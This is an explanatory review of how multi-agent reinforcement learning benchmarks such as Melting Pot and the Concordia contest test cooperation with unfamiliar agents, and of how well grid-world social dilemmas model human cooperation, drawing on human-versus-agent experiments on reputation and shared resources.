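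In a simple example, four players meet for ten rounds. Each round, a player can contribute 10 points, which gives all four players 4 points each, including the contributor. A lone contributor loses 6 points a round, while four contributors gain 6 each. There are three populations to compare. Unconditional contributors always contribute, and free riders never do. Cautious contributors start by contributing and spend 1 point a round watching the others, but stop doing both once they see someone free-ride.

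| One player's total from | Playing with three of its own kind | Playing with three free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional contributors | 60 | −60 |
| Cautious contributors | 50 | −7 |
| Free riders | 0 | 0 |

The unconditional contributors score best among themselves and worst among free riders. A cautious contributor placed with free riders loses 7 points in the first round and nothing after that. Choosing a population by its training score would therefore select the one that is easiest to exploit.

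### How Melting Pot tests agents

Melting Pot, from DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to test for this. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* introduced it with 21 games and about 85 tests, and *Melting Pot 2.0* expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 tests. A test has five steps:

1. Researchers train a population of agents in one of the games, which the designers call a substrate. They can use any training method and as much practice in the game as they like.
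2. The designers separately train "background players" for the same game. The agents under test, called focal players, never meet them during training.
3. The test fills the game's seats with a set mix of the two. Focal players are the majority in "resident" tests and the minority in "visitor" tests. In Clean Up, for example, one test puts four focal players with three free riders, and another puts three focal players with four altruists.
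4. Everyone plays without further training. The agents can respond to what they see, but their neural networks no longer change.
5. The score is the average return of the focal players. The background players' returns don't count.

The test draws an agent at random for each focal seat, so researchers can't assign one agent to clean and another to eat. The 2021 version also had tests in which copies of a single agent filled every seat. A population of specialists does badly in those tests, because when all seven seats hold copies of an agent that only eats, no agent cleans.

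To make a background player, the designers decide how it should behave and reward it in training for events that match that behaviour. For more complicated behaviour, they train several simple skills and write a short program that switches between them. One such player in Clean Up cleans only while others are cleaning. The designers then run each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and reject any that don't behave as intended.

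### What the score rewards

The behaviour that scores best depends on the background players, and it isn't always cooperation. These examples are from *Melting Pot 2.0*.

| Game | Background players | What earns the focal players most |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | four altruists | eating apples and never cleaning |
| Clean Up | three free riders | doing all the cleaning themselves |
| Clean Up | one player who cleans if at least two others do | having at least two members clean some of the time |
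| Coins | a cooperator or a defector | taking every coin |
| Coins | a reciprocator | taking only coins of their own colour |

Coins has seven tests. Four use reciprocators and reward cooperation, while the other three reward defection.

Which population wins can depend on the mix of tests. In the contribution game, for example, one test might use free riders, another unconditional contributors, and a third reciprocators who contribute until someone else fails to.

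| One player's total | With three free riders | With three unconditional contributors | With three reciprocators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional contributor | −60 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Cautious contributor | −7 | 50 | 50 | 31 |
| Free rider | 0 | 120 | 12 | 44 |

The free rider wins when there is one test with reciprocators. With three such tests, the averages become 36, 38.6 and 31.2, and the cautious contributor wins, even though the populations behave just as before.

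The designers partly addressed the complaint that they made the background players themselves. They trained these players alongside others likely to resemble the agents under test, so that the background players could cope with those agents. They also released the suite openly so that other researchers could add tests, and planned to use newer agents as background players. These steps make the background players more varied, but someone still has to decide how often each kind appears.

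A good score can also come from exploiting cooperators. The designers of the Clean Up test with altruists argue that eating is best for the group too, since the altruists will clean anyway and rarely eat. That defence doesn't work for Coins with a cooperative partner, because taking coins of the partner's colour lowers the pair's total.

The designers anticipated this problem and suggested also measuring the background players' average return and how equally they share it. They kept the focal players' return as the main score because they wanted a single clear measure for the whole suite. The total return of all players wouldn't work as that measure, because it is always zero in games where one player's gain is another's loss.

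Like efficiency, the focal players' average return doesn't show which players give up reward to cooperate. *Melting Pot 2.0* acknowledges this limitation for a Harvest map with rooms that one player can defend. Agents that took turns harvesting could share the apples more evenly than agents that shut others out, but they would score no higher. The suggested equality measure wouldn't help, because it covers only the background players.

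### The first results

For the 2021 paper, the designers trained agents with three reinforcement learning algorithms for a billion steps in each game. Selfish agents learned from their own rewards, and prosocial agents learned from the group's average reward. Selfish agents scored higher overall, but the results varied by type of test.

| Type of test | Result in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, and a game where players want to match but prefer different outcomes | with two of the algorithms, prosocial agents matched selfish ones in training but scored close to random with strangers |
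| Clean Up | only prosocial agents did clearly better than random |
| Cooking together | no agents beat random play, even in training |
| Competitive games | the algorithm V-MPO did best |
| Copies of one agent in every seat | some populations did badly because their members had specialized |

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* attributes the Stag Hunt result to the prosocial agents' training experience, in which they had learned only how to cooperate with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. But in tests where focal players weren't the majority, background players earned more on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. Whether prosocial training looks better than selfish training therefore depends on whether one measures the agents' own returns or those of their unfamiliar partners.

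Selfish agents still did better overall in 2022, but prosocial agents did best in Clean Up, two of the Harvest maps, the prisoner's dilemma and, this time, the Stag Hunt. The designers had changed the algorithms, the computing set-up and the tests, so it isn't clear what reversed the Stag Hunt result.

The published scores need careful reading because the designers rescaled them:

(agent's return − worst return) / (best return − worst return)

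The worst return usually came from an agent that moved at random, and the best from an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly on the test. If random play earns −100 and the exploiter earns 10, an agent that earns 0 scores 0.91 on a scale where the worst return is 0 and the best is 1. Something like this happened in Coins, where every population appeared to do well, but the designers found that none had learned to cooperate when they watched the agents play.

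In the Clean Up test with three free riders, the exploiter did no better than random play, which inflated the other agents' scores. In one set of cooking tests, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of a skilled partner's way, so a higher score in those tests did not mean more cooperation.

### The Melting Pot contest

A public contest in 2023 used four of the games: Clean Up, Territory, Allelopathic Harvest (where players choose which colour of berry to plant) and a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that 23 teams reached the final evaluation of 51 tests with unfamiliar background players. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

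The winning team didn't train its agents at all. It wrote a separate set of rules for each game, which included ways for its agents to recognize one another:

- In Clean Up, the agents lined up along a wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others became eaters. The cleaners also switched to eating if they saw enough other players in the water.
- In Territory, where players claim walls for points, each agent began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. It treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as an outsider, and tried to shoot outsiders it could reach.
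- In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents preferred to collect "defect" tokens.

At least two more of the top six teams built similar signals into their agents. These agents cooperated, but mostly with their own side. In one recorded game of Territory, two focal players removed the only background player and then shared its land.

Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked the teams only by the focal players' return. High-scoring teams often left the background players with low returns, and this was worse for hand-written rules than for trained agents. The organizers had assumed that trained agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and hadn't accounted for hand-written ones.

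They concluded that using several measures of welfare would have discouraged antisocial play, and that ranking teams game by game would have stopped them from winning through a few strong games. The top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others.

The organizers also suspect that the final tests were too similar to the 22 public ones. Teams could also tune their agents to 12 of the 51 final tests. For ten days before the final evaluation, they could submit agents to those 12, see their scores and make changes, though they couldn't see the background players' code.

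Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the entries to find out whether the best scores came from cooperative ability. They used labels for what each test demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. They estimated each entry's ability to meet seven of these demands, along with a "base chance" that applies whenever a demand is absent. Their model predicts the entry's score by multiplying seven numbers, one for each demand.

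Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.5. On a test that demands only reciprocity, its predicted score is 0.95⁶ × 0.5 = 0.37. An entry with a base chance of 0.85 and a reciprocity of 0.9 has a predicted score of 0.85⁶ × 0.9 = 0.34. The second entry is much better at reciprocity but is predicted to score lower on the test because it is weaker at everything else.

The real entries showed a similar pattern. High-scoring entries had much higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in tests that didn't reward cooperation. The evidence is only suggestive, because some labels applied to only a few tests and the model predicted several entries' scores poorly.

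### Language-model agents and newer results

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) continues this line of research with language models, reporting on a 2024 contest played entirely in text. Agents haggled over fruit, organized a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, chose a pub with friends, and played short social dilemmas on a reality show. A program called the game master described what happened after each action.

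The contest tried to correct some weaknesses of the earlier one. Its organizers designed most of the tests so that an agent could reach its goals only by finding outcomes that benefited both sides. They also used the best submissions as background players in the final evaluation, so that they had not built all the unfamiliar players themselves. Some tests included uncooperative partners to check whether agents could protect themselves.

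Twenty-five teams submitted agents. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" that the organizers used for comparison. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in tests that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

These figures aren't a reliable measure of today's language models. Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, which sometimes failed to produce a meaningful reply. Several participants also reported much higher scores in the development tests than in the final ones. The low scores may therefore reflect overfitting rather than a limit on what language models can do, according to Smith and colleagues.

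In the newer *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5 in a team with four different models. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's scores. In the cleaning game, one cooperative agent kept the apples growing for everyone, but this lowered its own return. In the harvesting game, the Claude agent stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard ran out of them.

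The difference comes from the rules of the two games. One player's cleaning helps even if nobody else cleans, but one player's restraint achieves little unless others also hold back. A current model can therefore keep cooperating with strangers in one dilemma but fail to sustain cooperation in another. The experiment used only one combination of models and no background players with known strategies, so it is hard to separate a model's tendency to cooperate from its response to these particular partners.

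Other recent work uses only parts of Melting Pot, so its results aren't comparable with the contest's. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six of the games, including Clean Up and the prisoner's dilemma, to train agents that model the players around them. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes agents that infer an unfamiliar partner's intentions when they can see only part of the game. These agents had the best average results in two coordination games and one Melting Pot game. Coordinating with a stranger who wants the same outcome is easier than cooperating with one who may gain by defecting, because the agent has to work out what its partner is doing but doesn't have to guard against exploitation.

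## Do these environments model cooperation among people?

Grid-world social dilemmas reproduce some broad patterns in human behaviour. People who can't talk to one another deplete a simulated commons much as selfish agents do, and both people and agents clean more when others can see who is cleaning. But few studies have compared people and agents directly. In the main one, the model predicted the direction of each effect but overestimated the size of most of them.

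### What researchers claim

Leibo and colleagues claim only to describe where a learning rule leads, and they apply their model only to cooperation by habit. They chose Q-learning partly because researchers regard this family of algorithms as a leading theory of how animals form habits. They acknowledge that their agents have nothing that directly corresponds to trust, one of the factors psychologists use to explain why some people cooperate more than others.

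Leibo and colleagues do not treat realism as a merit in itself, and say the simpler payoff tables would be preferable if grid worlds led to the same conclusions. They argue for grid worlds because Gathering and Wolfpack can have the same kind of payoff table but differ in whether cooperating or defecting is harder to learn. Anyone modelling a real dilemma would then have to ask which behaviour takes more skill. For example, cooperating takes no skill when it means leaving a neighbour's lobster traps alone, but it does when it means running a shared irrigation schedule.

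Hertz and colleagues say that payoff tables make experiments easy to repeat in different laboratories and countries, and give a clear standard of optimal play. But studies of long-lasting fisheries have found that the rules mostly concern where, when and how to fish, and much less how much to catch. A table in which each player picks "cooperate" or "defect" can't represent such rules. It also leaves out the ways people use their surroundings to coordinate, such as seeing where someone is heading and stepping aside.

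Grid worlds restore space, timing and the need to learn skills, and people can play them too. The games can therefore represent more features of a real dilemma, but this does not show that the agents in them behave like people.

### People and agents in Cleanup

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, compared 120 people with 120 agents, both playing Cleanup in groups of five. They asked whether people organize their cleaning differently when they can build a reputation for it.

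Each group of people played seven two-minute episodes in each of two conditions, and half the groups started with each condition. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same, and each person saw only their own bar. Participants earned half a penny per point on top of a fixed payment.

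The agents learned from their game rewards plus a penalty for cleaning more or less than the group average:

−α × (shortfall below the average) − β × (excess above the average)

The agents' running totals are compared at each step. Each step of cleaning adds 1 to an agent's total, and totals shrink by 3 per cent per step. The coefficient α, which applies to agents below the average, had a mean of about 2.7, and β, which applies to agents above it, had a mean of about 0.18. An agent one unit below the average therefore loses 2.7 points at that step, more than two apples are worth, while an agent one unit above loses 0.18. In the anonymous condition, agents received information only about players within nine squares.

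The results below are averages per episode. All the differences between conditions were statistically significant.

| | People: anonymous | People: identifiable | Agents: anonymous | Agents: identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's total score | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Steps the group spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Territoriality (higher means more separate areas of the river) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
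| Turn-taking | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The model predicted the direction of every change. The increase in cleaning is the least surprising, because the agents lose reward when they clean less than others. The predictions about where and when players clean are more informative. Identifiable agents shared the same areas of the river and took turns cleaning there, and people's behavior shifted in the same direction.

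The sizes of the effects match less well. Being identifiable raised the total score by 78 per cent for agents and 25 per cent for people. It raised the turn-taking score by 0.19 for agents and 0.04 for people.

"Turn-taking" may be too strong a term for what the people did. The turn-taking score is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river, and 1 if at least four other trips always separate a player's visits. If one of the five players, chosen at random, made each trip, the score would average about 0.59. Identifiable agents scored well above that, anonymous agents scored slightly below it, and people scored close to it in both conditions. If only three players made all the trips, again at random, the average would be about 0.40. The small rise among people could therefore mean that they shared the trips more evenly, without following a rotation.

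McKee and colleagues also estimated how much of the higher score was associated with turn-taking. It was 124 of 265 points (47 per cent) for agents and 71 of 245 points (29 per cent) for people.

The absolute scores of people and agents aren't comparable, because the two groups played with different settings. People react more slowly than agents, so the researchers adjusted the rules to create a similar dilemma. Apples grew faster for people, the orchard tolerated more pollution, and episodes had twice as many steps. A fine took 40 points from its target and 4 from the player who imposed it, compared with 50 and 1 during the agents' training.

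People said they cared more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale) than when they were anonymous (1.8). This supports the idea that reputation mattered. But the identifiable condition both made players recognizable and displayed everyone's contributions, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

The study also tested only one motive. Agents that disliked unequal rewards, or that cared about the group's total reward, might have predicted the same changes. To find out which motive best describes people, researchers would have to test several against the same human data.

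McKee and colleagues report that agents received less intrinsic than extrinsic reward, and conclude that they don't "live off" the intrinsic part. But the intrinsic reward can only subtract points, so its being smaller than the extrinsic reward doesn't show how strongly the penalty influenced the agents.

**What kind of dilemma did people face?** The researchers classified a person as a cooperator in an episode if they spent at least 76 steps cleaning. The average number of apples each person collected was:

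| | When the other four cooperate | When the other four defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 372 | 150 |
| Defector | 466 | 110 |

A defector did better than a cooperator when everyone else cleaned, but worse when nobody else did. The motive to defect was therefore greed rather than fear, as Hughes and colleagues found for agents. The experiment shows how people share a task that is worth doing even alone, but not whether they would cooperate if a lone cooperator did worse than the defectors.

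### What people do with a shared resource

*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) describes a closer human counterpart to Harvest. Much of the research by co-author Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, challenged the prediction that users will inevitably ruin a shared resource unless an outside authority stops them. Field studies had found that many communities create their own rules for managing such resources, although others fail to.

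The experiment involved 165 people in 33 groups of five. Each person moved around a grid collecting tokens worth 2 cents each, and new tokens grew depending on how many other tokens were nearby. A group started with 210 tokens and could collect about 665 in four minutes if it harvested carefully.

Each group played six rounds. In three of them, players could send text messages before the round, punish others during it, or do both, depending on the group. In the other three, they could do neither. Punishing someone cost one token and took two from the target.

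Groups that began without messages or punishment used up the resource in about 90 seconds, and even faster in the second and third rounds. This resembles what happened to the independent learners in Perolat and colleagues' study as they became better at finding apples.

The researchers estimated that groups collected about 92 more tokens when they could exchange messages, and the benefit grew with each round of talk. Groups that had talked in the first three rounds continued to do well after they no longer could, collecting about 121 more tokens than they otherwise would have. Groups often agreed to wait a set time before harvesting so that the tokens could multiply.

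Punishment alone had no clear benefit. Its estimated effect was about 4 tokens, with a standard error of 22. No players used it in half the rounds that allowed it, and many of those who couldn't communicate with each other reported that they feared retaliation.

The result of the human experiment differs from the results with agents in Harvest, where being able to hit or fine others helped protect the apples. The rules may explain much of the difference. Depending on the version, agents in Harvest could remove a rival from the game for a while or fine it heavily, whereas a person who lost two tokens could carry on collecting. The agents also had thousands of episodes to learn what led to a fine. The human experiment is a good reason not to conclude from the agent results that punishment alone would protect a real fishery, though it doesn't refute those results.

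### Starting from nothing

Each agent in the reputation study trained for 100 million steps, which would take about 69 days of continuous play at the speed people played. The participants played for 28 minutes, after tutorials that explained how pollution affects the apples. They also had years of experience with shared chores and with how others see people who avoid doing their share.

Hertz and colleagues acknowledge that these agents differ from people. People learn quickly and can reason with a model of the world, whereas an agent starts with a randomly initialized neural network. An agent's reward also leaves out most of the bodily needs people must balance.

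The best reply is that training stands in for everything that shaped a person before the experiment. Researchers can then stop the learning and compare only the resulting behaviour, as McKee and colleagues did. This approach is reasonable for predicting how a group behaves once its habits are established, but it doesn't justify treating the stages of training as stages in the history of a human group. For example, an agent that leaves apples alone because it hasn't learned to find them isn't like an early society that harvests sustainably.

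Agents can also learn norms during training. Hertz and colleagues describe an experiment by Köster and colleagues in which a poisonous berry took effect too late for agents to work out which berry had harmed them. When the environment marked agents that ate the berry and rewarded others for punishing them, the agents learned to avoid it. Forbidding a harmless berry too also helped, because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing and following rules. But the designers supplied both the rule and the reward for enforcing it, so the experiment shows how agents learn a norm, not how norms arise.

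Allelopathic Harvest is better evidence that agents can develop a convention themselves. Berries grow faster when most of them are the same colour, but the players prefer different colours. Some agents eventually learned to plant whichever colour was becoming dominant, even if they preferred another.

Slow learning from scratch is an objection to these learning models but not to payoff tables, which don't describe how long people take to learn or what they knew beforehand. The objection is more serious the more a study uses training to explain how cooperation begins.

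### Missing conversations and institutions

The most successful groups in the commons experiment talked to each other, which most grid-world agents can't do. The agents' designers also set fixed rules, whereas people often change theirs. Janssen and colleagues point to earlier laboratory studies in which punishment often cost groups more than it gained them. Groups had a net gain when the players could discuss whether to have fines and how large to make them.

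Researchers can add some of these missing features. In other studies, agents have exchanged goods, rewarded one another for cooperating or made binding contracts, and the language-model agents in the Concordia contest negotiated in words. Markov games can include a chat channel, but the usual experiments don't have one. Payoff-table experiments have the same limitation when their players can't talk.

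But adding a communication channel doesn't explain why talk helps people. Economists call such talk "cheap" because nobody has to keep a promise, yet it raised the harvest. It may help people coordinate, build trust or put pressure on one another. Hertz and colleagues note that no multi-agent learning model explained the effect when they wrote. Until one does, a community can't learn much from these models about talking, which is one of the most effective things it can do.

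People can often avoid someone who has treated them badly, but a player in Cleanup has to stay with its group. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) tested partner choice with 32 agents that learned to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With random matching in densely connected networks, most populations ended up always defecting. Agents cooperated much more when they could choose their partners.

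Telling agents whom they were playing could undo this benefit. When agents knew their partner's identity but saw only the partner's most recent action, fewer than 30 per cent of interactions ended in mutual cooperation. Defectors could pick out agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. When agents saw the partner's last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation rose above 50 per cent, and knowing identities no longer made a clear difference.

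This result differs from that of the Cleanup study, in which being identifiable helped people cooperate, but the conditions also differed. Players in the Cleanup study also saw how much each person had cleaned, and the agents in that study lost reward for cleaning less than others. Son and colleagues gave their agents no concern for reputation. Defectors can use names to find victims, but cooperators can avoid defectors if they have a record of past behaviour. Neither study supports a general rule that identifying players promotes cooperation.

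### Motives as fixed numbers

In the reputation study, the designers gave each agent a fixed level of concern for its standing, with α between 2.4 and 3.0, so the agents don't learn this concern from how others behave. Hertz and colleagues describe a common approach in this field, in which researchers find that selfish agents fail where people succeed, add a social preference, and show that the new agents cooperate. Such a result shows that the preference is enough to produce cooperation, but not that people cooperate for that reason, especially since several different preferences can solve the same game.

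The commons experiment suggests that a fixed number may not capture how people respond to punishment. A punishment always took two tokens, but punished participants slowed their harvesting after a group discussion and behaved no differently from anyone else without one. Janssen and colleagues suggest that an unexplained punishment is unclear because it could be for taking too much, moving too fast or harvesting in the wrong place.

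In *A behavioral perspective on the governance of common resources*, Janssen argues that the older theory of selfish, rational actors can't explain what researchers observe in shared-resource systems. A better account would include trust, norms, reputation and people's tendency to cooperate if others do, all of which could depend on the setting.

This objection applies to any model that turns motives into a formula, including the economic models from which grid-world researchers borrowed inequity aversion. The best defence is to use the formula to predict something it wasn't designed to produce. The reputation model partly passes this test. Its penalty concerns how much each agent cleans, but it also correctly predicted that the areas of the river people used would be less separate. A stricter test would keep the same α and β and predict behaviour in a different game.

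A learning agent with a fixed reward formula can also respond to a fine differently in different situations, but it would have to observe the conversation around the fine and learn from it what the fine meant. Most of these games have nothing that could give a punishment meaning, and this is a bigger obstacle than the fixed formula.

### Too many moving parts

Small changes to a grid world can remove the dilemma, and changes to the learning rule can make defecting agents cooperate. If agents behave like people, it may therefore be hard to tell which of the many settings is responsible. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), some of whom helped develop the benchmark, make this criticism in *Collective cooperative intelligence*. They note that the simulations require a lot of computation, are strongly affected by chance, and are hard to interpret because they have so many adjustable settings.

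One approach replaces the learning algorithm with equations for its average behaviour and uses environments simple enough to map completely. In one example, two players decide at each step whether to contribute to a public good. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the environment will collapse. After a collapse, both players lose 5 points per step until the environment recovers, with a 1 per cent chance of recovery at each step.

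The discount factor determines what the players learn:

- Below about 0.7, they always learn to defect.
- Above about 0.85, they always learn to cooperate.
- In between, the result depends on how cooperative they were at the start.

In the middle range, the players' behavior also depends on their history. If the discount factor slowly rises while they are learning, they switch from defection to cooperation at about 0.83. If it then falls, they keep cooperating until it reaches about 0.7. At a discount factor of 0.75, one pair could therefore cooperate while an identical pair defects. A researcher who trained agents only once, from one starting point, would see one outcome and might mistake it for the only one.

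Barfuss and colleagues expect to find similar effects in large simulations, but how widely they occur is still unknown. The simpler model also leaves out much of what grid worlds were meant to add. Its players have no river to reach and no prey to chase, so cooperating takes no more skill than defecting. The two kinds of model work best together. Researchers can use the equations to find possible causes and the grid worlds to check whether those causes still matter when cooperation is difficult to carry out.

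Deep learning models in grid worlds are particularly hard to analyse because many settings could explain their results. Human experiments also depend on choices such as the size of a fine, but a two-by-two payoff table has far fewer such settings.

### People who aren't alike

Experiments usually give every agent the same abilities and stakes, and often the same learning settings. People who share a resource are rarely so equal. A farmer at the top of an irrigation canal can take water before anyone downstream, one fishing crew may have a much larger boat than another, and a newcomer may take years to learn what older residents know. These differences affect who can exploit whom and who can take less without hardship.

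The reputation study added some variety by giving its agents slightly different values of α and β, but each began with an untrained network and trained for the same number of steps. Its human participants weren't very varied either, since all came from one university's participant pool and their average age was 21.5.

Other researchers have already varied some of these conditions. Demir and colleagues gave agents unequal rewards and powers, and Wolfe and Plotkin showed that unequal learning rates can lead a population from defection to cooperation. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to draw conclusions about society from groups of identical agents, but it gives little reason to reject the games themselves. It applies equally to the standard prisoner's dilemma, where both players have the same payoffs.

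Researchers who add differences among agents also need to know which ones matter. Barfuss and colleagues list the effect of diversity on cooperation in large groups as an open problem. Without measurements from real people, a researcher could choose whichever mixture of agents gives the desired result.

### People and agents in the same game

The difficulty of turning a research simulation into something people can play has been one practical obstacle to better tests. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, describe two free tools that make this easier. CoGrid is a library for building grid worlds, and Multi-User Gymnasium runs them in a web browser for any combination of people and agents. It also handles waiting rooms, surveys and data collection.

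The same CoGrid environment can run in a fast version for training and a slower one for people. In a cooking game, the fast version reached 5.6 million steps per second across 1,024 copies. The slower version ran at about 450 steps per second, which is more than enough for people, who played Cleanup at about 17.

In games with several people, each player's browser runs its own copy of the game and predicts what the others will do until their actions arrive. If a prediction is wrong, the browser goes back and recalculates the affected steps. This keeps the game responsive even on a slow connection, which matters when two players are reaching for the same apple.

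McDonald and Gonzalez tested the tools with Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver soup. They analysed 18 pairs of people and 23 people who each played with a trained agent. Over 20 episodes, the human pairs improved steadily, while the pairs with an agent showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the agent could do most of the work alone, which hid any improvement by its partner.

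This demonstrated the software and did not test cooperation in a dilemma, since both players had the same goal of delivering as many dishes as possible. The agent had also stopped learning before the experiment. But the same approach could test several of the objections to grid worlds as models of people.

A researcher could put one trained agent in a Cleanup group with four people and control how often it cleans. If people are conditional cooperators, they should clean less when the agent stops, even if the researcher keeps the river equally clean by other means. Telling some groups that the agent is a program would show whether people treat it as a member with a reputation or as part of the environment.

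Researchers could also record each person's choices from the first episode onwards and compare them with those of several kinds of agent. This would test how people learn, which comparing averages after training can't do. They could add a chat before each round of Harvest and see whether an agent that understands language predicts which agreements people will keep. The strongest test would be to publish the agents' predictions for a new map before anyone plays it.
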